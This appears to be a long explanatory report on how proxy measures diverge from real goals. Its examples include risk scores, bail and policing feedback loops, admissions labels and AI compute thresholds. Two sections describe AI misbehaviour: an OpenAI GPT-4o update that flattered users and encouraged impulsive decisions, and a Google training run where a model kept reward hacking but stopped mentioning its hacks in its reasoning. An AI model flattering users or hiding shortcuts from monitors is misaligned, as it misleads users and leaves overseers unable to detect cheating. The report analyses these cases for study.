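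The race result needs careful interpretation because the test tends to favour outcomes that are nearly the same for everyone. In these data, 93% of students are white. After step 1, a score with no information about race would give every student a 93% chance of being white, with an average loss of about 0.25. The equivalent loss is 0.69 for an outcome that half the students have, such as above-median grades. Predicting grades somewhat better than chance doesn't close this gap, so a model could fail the test even if it were useless for predicting race.

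Coston's result for family income supports the same conclusion. The model barely predicted which students came from high-income families, with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Yet its loss was lower for income than for grades for 92% of students, the same share who were not in the high-income group. Step 1 corrects the level of the predictions, but it doesn't make a rare outcome as hard to predict as a common one. A fairer comparison might measure how much the score improves on a constant guess for each outcome.

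Race is still a concern. The model's AUC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades. Records missing from the data set, particularly those of non-white applicants, may account for some of this difference.

### What an inconclusive result means

Coston's test limits how often a bad model passes, but not how often a good model fails to pass. An inconclusive result can come from a small sample, a model that predicts the wrong thing, or, as with income, outcomes that are not equally hard to predict.

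Coston tested whether COMPAS scores predicted re-arrest better than they predicted being under 25 or being Black. The age test was clearly inconclusive, though under-25s were a minority even among the highest-scoring defendants, which may have affected the result. The race test narrowly missed the required threshold of 0.025, with a p-value of 0.0255. The scores would have passed if Coston had tested race alone at the usual threshold of 0.05.

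Even a clear pass would not have shown that the scores measure offending. The test assumes that the permissible outcome is closer than the impermissible one to the intended outcome, and Coston stresses that re-arrest is a debatable choice. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail and had no chance to reoffend.

Coston recommends getting more evaluation data after an inconclusive result. If the result is still inconclusive, the model builder should reconsider the label and the whole prediction task. Repeatedly adjusting the model until it passes would make the test meaningless, because one version would eventually pass by chance.

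### Comparing several labels

Auditors can also train models on different labels and check whether the models select different people, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The choice of label is less of a concern if the models select mostly the same people. If they select very different people, someone has to decide which label is closest to the system's purpose. Auditors can't decide this from the comparison alone, because all the labels may be wrong in the same way.

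*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) introduces AEquity, a method meant to identify a biased label from a small sample. It estimates how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. If the model needs very different amounts for Black and White patients with the same label, the label may mean different things for the two groups.

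The researchers tested AEquity on the three labels from the health cost study, using a sample of 1,024 patients. Among patients whom the total-cost label marked as high-risk, the two groups differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, meaning that one group needed about 1.4 times as much data as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Models for all three labels had similar predictive power, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed which labels were biased.

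This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because AEquity probably detected a known bias in an artificial copy of the same data. The AEquity researchers used only publicly available data, and Obermeyer and colleagues released an artificial version of their data set because they couldn't publish patients' records. The method also chooses the label under which the groups look most alike, which may not be the one closest to what the decision-maker wants. In a separate survey data set, it chose death within five years over death within one year because the two racial groups differed less on that label. A hospital deciding who needs urgent care might still need to know who is likely to die within a year.

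Ceccon and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown true labels by introducing the errors themselves. In seven data sets, they changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for some members of a disadvantaged group, trained models on the altered data, and tested them on unaltered data. They also removed members of the group from the training data. Removing people did less harm than many researchers assume, but wrong labels could do far more, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group.

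These experiments isolate the effect of a bad label because the researchers know which labels they changed. The test data don't contain the errors the researchers added, but they may still contain errors from the original data. In COMPAS, one of the seven data sets, even the unaltered label is not a direct record of offending.

### The size and cause of the gap

The health study quantifies the gap because its data include measures of illness that don't depend on cost. The size of the gap varies with the method. At the 97th percentile, it is one chronic condition per patient. As a share of the patients selected, it is about 13 percentage points if the hospital changes the label, and 29 points in the simulation. No comparable figure exists for benefit fraud or offending because the records don't include the intended outcome.

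Audits also provide little evidence of how common large gaps are. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined eight systems that predict people's futures and found at least partial evidence in every one that the target didn't match what the system's users cared about. They chose these systems for being especially consequential, so the result can't be generalised to all such systems.

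Auditors can measure a gap more easily than they can find its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues knew the algorithm's inputs and label, which companies usually keep secret, so they could trace the bias to lower spending on Black patients. This explains how using cost as the label produced the gap, but not why the company chose it. Insurance claims made cost easy to measure, the rest of the industry used it, and buyers may have wanted it. Auditors can't tell from the scores which reason was decisive, because the scores would be the same in each case.

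Organisations don't always answer questions about these systems. When Scientific American sought comment for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight leading health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined. In Britain, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had to use freedom of information law to obtain DWP's analysis of disparities. The charity's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that DWP promised to publish such analyses only after a parliamentary committee criticised how little the department understood about the effects of machine learning.

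Contracts, design documents and records of rejected labels would be better evidence of motive than scores are. A manufacturer could also offer hospitals a health score at the same price as the cost score, to see which hospitals had been using the cost score only because it was convenient.

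## Proxies used by AI developers and regulators

Lawmakers usually have to explain why they chose a measure, so their motives are easier to trace than those of a company that sells a score. To decide which AI models need extra oversight, the European Union and California both use training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) as a proxy for what the model could do. AI developers also use proxies when they train and test their models, and OpenAI and Google have each described a case in which this went wrong.

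### Training compute as a proxy for danger

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), single calculations such as an addition or multiplication.

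California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold. According to the National Law Review, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its most demanding duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law is meant to prevent catastrophic harm, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
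|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| What compute stands in for | Capabilities equal to those of the most advanced models | Potential for catastrophic harm |
| Model above the threshold | The developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk | The law applies |
| Model below the threshold | The European Commission can still designate it | The law doesn't apply |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

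Both laws therefore use compute as a proxy, but in Europe other evidence can overturn the presumption that compute creates, while in California compute alone is decisive.

SB 53 also indicates why compute appeals to lawmakers. Under the section on future changes to the law's definitions, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

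Compute does well on the first two criteria. Suppose a developer plans to run 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer knows in advance that the model will be above the European threshold but below the Californian one. A test of whether the model can help someone build a weapon can only be run once the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try.

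Compute meets the third criterion less well because developers usually keep their figures secret. An inspector with access to a company's records could check the figures, but outsiders have to estimate them.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

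The figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*. SB 53 counts those stages too, so the models were not below the threshold just because the figure left them out. A commenter pointed out in reply that "most" means Anthropic's strongest models could have used more.

One model above the compute threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer under SB 53. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, so the law would not have required one for most of the Claude models released in 2026, though Anthropic can still publish them voluntarily. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had escaped regulation because the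 rules relied on this threshold alone.

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate in two ways as technology improves. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a capability that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in three years, so the law would miss it. Cheaper computing also lets more developers cross the threshold, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out. Some of their models may by then be far behind the frontier and pose little danger.

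California's legislature anticipated the problem and required the Department of Technology to report every year on whether the definitions still reflect the technology. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first deadline as 1 January 2027. But the department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but amendments replaced this power with the yearly report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

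### The case for keeping a compute threshold

The disclosure shows that 10²⁶ is now a poor threshold, but a lower one might still work. McCandlish said that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. He added that the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

A lower threshold would also cover more companies. The investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that set the threshold at 10²⁵. He thought the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). McCandlish's point that Anthropic would have more models under regulation doesn't fully address this objection, because a large company can afford the paperwork more easily than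 a startup can.

A revenue test could protect startups, as it partly does in SB 53, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A small company with a dangerous model would avoid the strictest duties. According to the California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version with a $100 million revenue threshold, legislators added the test to avoid overburdening smaller startups. They gave up some safety for lighter regulation, so at least part of the gap between what the law covers and what is dangerous was deliberate.

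The best argument for a compute threshold is that it can select models for closer examination, even if it can't identify the dangerous ones. A threshold that is too low mostly costs money, while one that is too high leaves dangerous models unexamined. The argument is stronger for the European law because a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends a narrow law but argues that its value depends on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

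Compute would also become a less useful proxy if dangerous models needed so little of it that many unmonitored data centres could train one. The LessWrong post raises this concern about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Lowering the threshold would help only as long as inspectors could find everyone who exceeded it.

### Pretraining loss and other alternatives

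In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which developers first train a language model to predict text. The loss is the model's average log loss, the error measure from Coston's test, over the pieces of text it has to predict. A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

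Loss reflects better training methods, which compute does not. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, taken from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the less capable model, first.

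Kaplan's comparisons between companies are rough because each company measures loss on different text and the capability tests used different settings. The comparison among the three Claude models avoids the problem of different text.

Developers could also raise a model's loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a highly capable model could do without the letter Z. Loss is an average, so if a model's loss rose by 5 on 2% of the pieces of text it predicts, its overall loss would rise by 0.1. Its ability to write code might not change at all. Larsen and his colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways to slow development.

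A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes Kaplan's concern that this could make models more likely to depart from what people intend. Limiting the proxy could thus increase the danger that the limit was meant to reduce. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and said that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents.

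Kaplan also proposes tracking a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute among uses.

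These measures are closer to what lawmakers care about, but they are still proxies. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each extra point always means the same increase. The rise from 133 to 140 on Anthropic's index may therefore be more or less than twice as important as a 3.5-point rise elsewhere on it. A law that used such an index would also need someone to choose the tests and stop developers from training specifically for them.

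Most of the alternatives also lack the main advantage of compute, which is that developers can estimate it before training a model. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained. A law could use compute to identify models in advance and capability tests to decide what their developers must do.

The legal record suggests that this gap arose mainly because danger is hard to measure. Lawmakers wanted something that developers could count early, and no direct measure of danger qualified. They also knew that compute was an imperfect proxy. The preamble to the European Act describes it as one of several approximations of capability, and both laws provide for updates. Difficulty in stating the goal may also have contributed in Europe, where "high-impact capabilities" refers to how advanced a model is rather than to the harm it could do. California defined the harm quite precisely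 but still had to use compute.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. A test result had looked good, but a few people had thought something was wrong. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

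In reinforcement learning, a developer combines several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that earn a high total. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means that an answer was bad, but users may also prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new signal had probably weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

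Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of 20% in the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weight rises to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Changing the weights can therefore reverse which behaviour the training encourages.

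OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. Testing changes separately would miss this kind of problem.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. But none of the tests used to approve the launch specifically measured sycophancy.

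Some expert testers who tried the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company had measured whether people liked an answer soon after reading it, but it wanted the model to be useful to them over time. In an earlier statement about the withdrawal, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who is thinking of stopping their medication may like an answer that praises the decision and only later find out that the advice was bad. This is the delayed evaluation that Naggita and Aguma describe, with OpenAI using the immediate reaction in place of the later outcome.

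Difficulty in stating the goal can explain only part of this. The testers had trouble articulating what was wrong, which made their warning easier to dismiss. But OpenAI's published rules already told its models not to be sycophantic before the launch, and the company had not turned that rule into a test. Chang et al.'s experiments suggest another reason, which is that people tend to give more weight to numerical information.

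Another plausible cause is that thumbs-up clicks are easy to collect in large numbers, whereas finding out whether advice helped someone takes much longer. But a test for obvious flattery would not have required a long study, so this difference can't fully explain why OpenAI had none. OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, so there is no direct evidence that time pressure was a cause.

This explanation comes from the company, which had reasons to describe the episode as an oversight. A business that benefits when people enjoy its product may also give that enjoyment too much weight. Internal records of the launch decision would help distinguish the effect of this incentive from a simple failure to test.

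OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was not numerical and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy. The new tests would catch a repeat of this mistake, and the change to launch decisions could also help with problems that nobody has written a test for yet.

### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

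Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. One form of cheating is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a program may work out which cases the grader will check and write code that handles only those.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

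*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

What the model wrote about itself suggested that hacking had fallen by more than half in the run, but the solutions suggested that it had increased. Google could see the difference only because it had a second measure that did not depend on the model's own account.

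Counting words also seems to exaggerate how much the model stopped admitting to. If there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the change in the solutions, the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number of mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. That is a fall of about 10%, compared with 61% for hacking-related words. The model may have continued to mention most of its hacks but in fewer or vaguer words. This calculation assumes that the features of the solutions rose at the same rate as the number of hacks, which may not be exactly true.

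Google compared the run with a similar one in which the process that gave the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence about its effect on the hacking itself, because the reported comparison covers only what the model wrote. Without the penalty, hacking might have increased by more or less than 26%.

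The run was small and was not part of training any model Google released, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google uses the result to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Such penalties might make the reasoning look better but deprive the developer of a way to detect cheating.

Accident is the best-supported cause here. Google meant to discourage shortcuts, and nobody had chosen to use the model's words as a proxy for its conduct. Naggita and Aguma's three causes all concern how decision-makers think or what they can express, so they don't cover a case in which the intended rule was clear but the software applied it to the wrong text. Checking exactly which text the penalty could apply to might have prevented this error, whereas better definitions would not have.

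## How the gap distorts the data later used for training

A court that uses a risk tool also produces the records from which a model builder will make the next one. Applied to bail, the loop that Naggita and Aguma describe has four steps:

1. A model builder trains the proxy model on past cases, using inputs such as the defendant's prior record.
2. The court scores new defendants and releases those with a low predicted risk.
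3. Events outside the court determine who appears. Transport, working hours and reminders may all matter.
4. The court stores each outcome alongside the proxy model's inputs, and the model builder trains the next model on these files.

The damage occurs in the fourth step, because the file contains only what the first model used. If someone with an old conviction misses a hearing because a bus broke down, the file shows only the conviction and the missed hearing. Naggita and Aguma write that such data "falsely portrays" people who face obstacles.

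### A bail example

Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants. Half have transport and receive reminders, and 90% of them appear in court. The other half have neither, and 70% appear. In the first half, 30% have a prior record, compared with 60% in the second, perhaps because police patrol more heavily where those defendants live. Within each half, people with and without a record are equally likely to appear.

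| | People with a record | Of whom missed court | People without a record | Of whom missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and reminders | 150 | 15 | 350 | 35 |
| Neither | 300 | 90 | 200 | 60 |
| Total | 450 | 105 (23.3%) | 550 | 95 (17.3%) |

If the files mention prior records but not transport or reminders, the next model learns only from the bottom row. It will add 6 percentage points of risk for a prior record, even though a record has no effect on attendance.

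This is correct as a prediction. Among another 1,000 similar defendants, about 23% of those with a record would miss court, so an ordinary accuracy test would show no error. But the prediction is weak, because prior records capture only about 9% of the variation in risk that transport and reminders explain.

Problems arise when the court uses the prediction to decide what to do. If it detains everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it will detain all 450 people with a record. This prevents 105 missed hearings but also detains 345 people who would have appeared. The share of released defendants who miss court falls from 20% to 17.3%, so the policy looks like a success. Giving transport and reminders to the 500 people without them could prevent 100 missed hearings without detaining anyone, but the court would not learn of this option from the files.

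That comparison assumes that transport and reminders cause the difference between the halves. In real data, defendants who have them might also be more likely to have something else that improves attendance, such as a steady job. Recording the missing input would improve the court's predictions, but to find out whether the remedy works, the court would have to offer it to randomly selected defendants and compare their attendance with that of the others.

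Naggita and Aguma suggest that decision-makers ask whether to build the next dataset from the features of the proxy model, the evaluation model or both, and whom that dataset will misrepresent. The court in the example could note at release whether each defendant has a way to get to the hearing, and later ask those who missed it why. A model builder with these notes would see that a defendant's record makes no difference once transport and reminders are known.

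### People the model refuses

So far the court has released everyone, so it knows everyone's outcome. Once it detains all defendants with a record, its new data cover only the 550 people without one, a problem known as selective labels. The model builder can then no longer use new cases to correct the old estimate of what difference a record makes. If the city began sending reminders to everybody and people with records became as reliable as anyone else, the court wouldn't find out.

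Selective labels can also make a group look safer than it is. Suppose judges release defendants with a criminal record only when a relative in the courtroom promises to bring them back, and 95% of these defendants appear in court. If the court doesn't note these promises in its files, the next model trained on them will treat a criminal record as a sign of reliability. It will recommend releasing defendants with a record who have no such relative.

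Statisticians can partly correct for missing outcomes by giving more weight to released people who resemble the detained ones. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that such methods typically need every kind of case to have a real chance of producing an outcome. If no judge ever releases a certain kind of defendant, the data will contain no similar released people to give more weight to, however many cases the court collects.

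Some decision-makers can collect the missing outcome data. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, accepting any extra defaults in order to learn how such applicants repay. But a child-protection agency could hardly ignore a random share of serious reports to see which children come to harm.

### Outcomes that the decision changes

Complete records can mislead too, because the decision may have altered the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues point out that someone who grants an opportunity, such as a loan, needs to know what would happen if the applicant received it, whereas someone who chooses whom to help needs to know what would happen without the help. The recorded outcomes of people who received help don't show what would have happened without it, and the error is largest for those who benefited most.

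Retraining on such data can make an agency alternate between visiting families and not visiting them. Suppose that in a certain kind of family, 40% of children come to harm if no social worker visits and 10% if one does. The agency visits families with a predicted risk above 20%. In the first year it visits these families and records harm in 10% of cases. A model trained on that year's data predicts a risk of 10%, so the agency stops visiting and the rate rises to 40%. The next model predicts a risk of 40%, so the agency resumes its visits and the cycle repeats.

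Researchers call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce leaves it unchanged. *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, explains that a stable model may be impossible to find when a small change in the model causes a large change in outcomes. The agency's 20% cut-off has this effect, because the visits end when predicted risk drops from just above it to just below.

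Pooling the data from all years would reduce the swings, but the prediction would settle near 20%, which is neither the risk with a visit nor the risk without one. The agency would do better to record which families it visited and estimate the two risks separately, provided the visited and unvisited families are otherwise comparable.

### Past decisions as labels

When nobody has recorded a suitable outcome, model builders often use past human judgements as labels. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates the risk with two imaginary colleagues. One builds a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and she fixes it by adding more photographs of women. The other trains a program on people's ratings of job candidates and notices that it rarely rates women as suitable. He also adds more women to his data, but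 nothing changes, because the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

Past decisions can still contain information that outcomes lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child abuse and neglect hotline, where existing models predict whether the authorities will remove a child from the home. The hotline's staff also want to investigate cases where a child is in danger but the family needs a different kind of help. A model trained only on removals would tend to rank these cases too low.

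The researchers first train a model to predict the staff's decisions, then check whether each prediction rests on many workers' decisions or only a few. Where the workers seem to agree, the researchers use the workers' decision as the label, and otherwise they use the recorded outcome. This made the model significantly more precise on high-risk cases that the removal data had not captured.

The method treats agreement among workers as a sign that they are right, but workers who share a prejudice will also agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that we can't distinguish expertise from shared error using the data alone. They suggest comparing how often the decisions single out each demographic group. A difference can be a reason to suspect shared error, but the comparison can't confirm it or rule it out.

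### Biased scores in university admissions

A researcher needs to know how biased past judgements were to measure how much of that bias passes into a model. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) added the bias themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by the same average amount, from 0 to 2.5 points, with some random variation, and trained models on the altered scores.

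The models received each application as a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers left out gender as an input, but a model could easily recover it from the embeddings, with an AUC of 99.6%.

To measure bias, Isley and colleagues made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predicted scores. For labels altered in this way, they prove that the difference is:

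bias = bias without the alteration + 2b × g

Here b is the average number of points added for men and taken from women, and g is how much changing the cues raises the estimated probability that the applicant is male. The estimate of g was 0.91, so the models reproduced about nine-tenths of the bias in the labels. If b is 1, the labels favour men by 2 points and the predictions favour them by 1.82.

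The first term was −0.64, so a model trained on the original scores favoured women slightly. The officers themselves may not have, because Isley and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's scores once they accounted for the qualifications the officers look for. They suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant quality that is more common among women, such as public service, and that signs of being female stood in for it. In the bail example, a prior record stands in for missing transport in the same way.

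A hiring tool at Amazon marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Most accounts blame biased past hiring decisions, but another possible explanation is that the tool lacked some information relevant to the job. The two explanations call for different repairs, and the tool's behaviour alone doesn't show which is right.

When the programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women among those admitted fell steadily as the bias grew, and was almost zero when the bias reached 2.5 points. The average original score of the admitted group fell too, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

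Isley and colleagues write that models can amplify bias as well as inherit it. Their formula doesn't show amplification, since g cannot exceed 1 and so the predictions take on at most the bias added to the labels. The cut-off can magnify the effect, because in a competitive programme a difference of a point or two can decide who gets a place.

### Replacing the inputs

As a correction, Isley and colleagues propose changing the model's inputs while keeping the biased labels. With the admissions staff, they listed 396 items that the officers consider relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of a recommendation. A language model scored every application on each item, and the prediction model used only these scores, which the researchers call rubric embeddings.

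Gender was much harder to recover from the rubric scores (AUC 61.7%). Changing the gender cues made almost no difference to the predictions at any level of added bias. Of the methods compared, the rubric also produced the admitted classes with the best original scores and the most even balance of men and women.

Other corrections were less successful:

- Removing names, pronouns and other cues before computing the embeddings still left enough information to recover gender with an AUC of 81.3%.
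- Removing everything in the embeddings that correlates with gender pushed the admission rates of men and women together, even though the women in this pool were better qualified on average. The admitted class had lower scores as a result.
- Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application removed the measured bias, but it also took away the small advantage that had stood in for women's unrecorded qualities. Fewer women got in, and the class was weaker.

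However, the test favours the rubric, because the researchers treated the officers' scores as correct and had built the rubric from those officers' scoring guide. They also revised the rubric when an early model disagreed strongly with the officers. If the officers overlook a quality that matters, the rubric will probably omit it too, and the experiment couldn't detect this.

The added bias was also easy for the rubric to exclude, because it depended only on gender, which the rubric leaves out. In another test, Isley and colleagues added a bias towards applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still treated male and female versions of an application alike, but the quality of the class fell as the bias grew. Since the rubric lists an applicant's subject, the models could learn to give it too much weight. A rubric stops a model from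 using irrelevant facts, but the model can still learn the wrong weights for relevant ones from biased labels.

### Extra inputs with the wrong label

When Isley and colleagues gave a model both the rubric and the embeddings, it predicted the biased scores better than the rubric alone did, but it predicted the original scores less well. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had predicted this result for models that learn from a proxy label.

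A simple model from their preprint illustrates how large the harm can be. In it, arrests depend on offending and on how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood. Every quantity has a variance of 1, and the links from offending to arrest, from policing to arrest, and from past to future offending each have a strength of 0.4. Suppose the neighbourhood itself has no effect on offending. The table gives the average squared error, calculated from these figures, of models trained to predict future arrests.

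| Inputs | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting offending |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same prediction for everyone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighbourhood makes the model clearly better at predicting arrests, but the resulting model is worse at predicting offending than giving everyone the same score. It gives the neighbourhood a weight of +0.37, while the best weight for predicting offending is −0.08. The weights differ because heavy patrols inflate arrest records.

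These figures depend on the chosen strengths. The researchers' comparison on health data is closer to practice, although it uses an artificial copy of patients' records. In that comparison, the smaller model found more high-need patients than the larger one, which also used past medical costs and demographic details. The larger model also selected fewer Black patients, regardless of how many places the care programme had.

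The result complicates Naggita and Aguma's advice to record the missing inputs, because the label needs to be checked first. In the bail example, the court wants people to appear and the label records whether they did, so adding data on transport helps. But if the court wants to prevent crime and the label is a new arrest, adding data on where defendants live may make the next model worse.

### Patrols that produce their own crime records

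Arrest records feed back into policing when a department uses them to decide where to patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this feedback with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded crime, and its colour shows which of two areas the crime happened in. Every day, the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

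Suppose an officer is equally likely to find a crime in either area. The department should end up dividing its patrols evenly, but it generally doesn't. The long-run division is random and depends on the first few records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a division close to 90:10 is as likely as one close to 50:50.

The result is worse if the areas differ even slightly. When an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the model it eventually gets almost all of them.

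Crime reports from residents limit the problem, because residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second area in the 10% and 11% example 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, which is close to the right share. With figures for drug use in two parts of Oakland, California, the area with more drug use gets about 60%, while its correct share is 56.7%. But the formula assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate. Reports would be a poorer check where people distrust the police and seldom call them.

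The researchers also propose a correction that needs no new data. The department discards the record of each crime that an officer discovers with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to that area. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to one area and 10 to the other, and officers find a crime on one visit in ten in either area. They will find nine crimes in the first area and one in the second. After the department discards 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, an average of 0.9 crimes remains for each area, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates.

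Ensign and colleagues tested this on PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes and their aftershocks. They simulated a year of policing in Oakland 300 times. Without the correction, the program's forecasts varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right ratio. With the correction, they stayed around the right ratio but were still noisy.

These simulations show what could happen, not what happened in Oakland. The simulated officers find crime in exact proportion to how common it is, and only the forecast affects where they go. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if discoveries and reports don't follow the true crime rates.

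### When a tiny measurement error is enough

The loops described so far involve missing causes, missing cases or badly biased labels. *Proxy Variables and Feedback Effects in Decision Making* (Clyde, 2023) shows that a serious false belief can survive even when a measure is almost perfect, if the people who use the measure treat it as perfect.

In Clyde's main example, town leaders decide how many police officers to hire. More police reduce crime, but the leaders don't know by how much, so they compare recorded police numbers with crime rates across many towns. The records contain small random errors. Statisticians have long known that such errors make an effect look weaker than it is:

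believed effect = true effect × V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance of actual police numbers, and E is the variance of the recording errors. If towns differ a lot in how many officers they hire, V is much larger than E and the belief is nearly correct. If towns hardly differ, most of the recorded variation is error, so police appear to have little effect.

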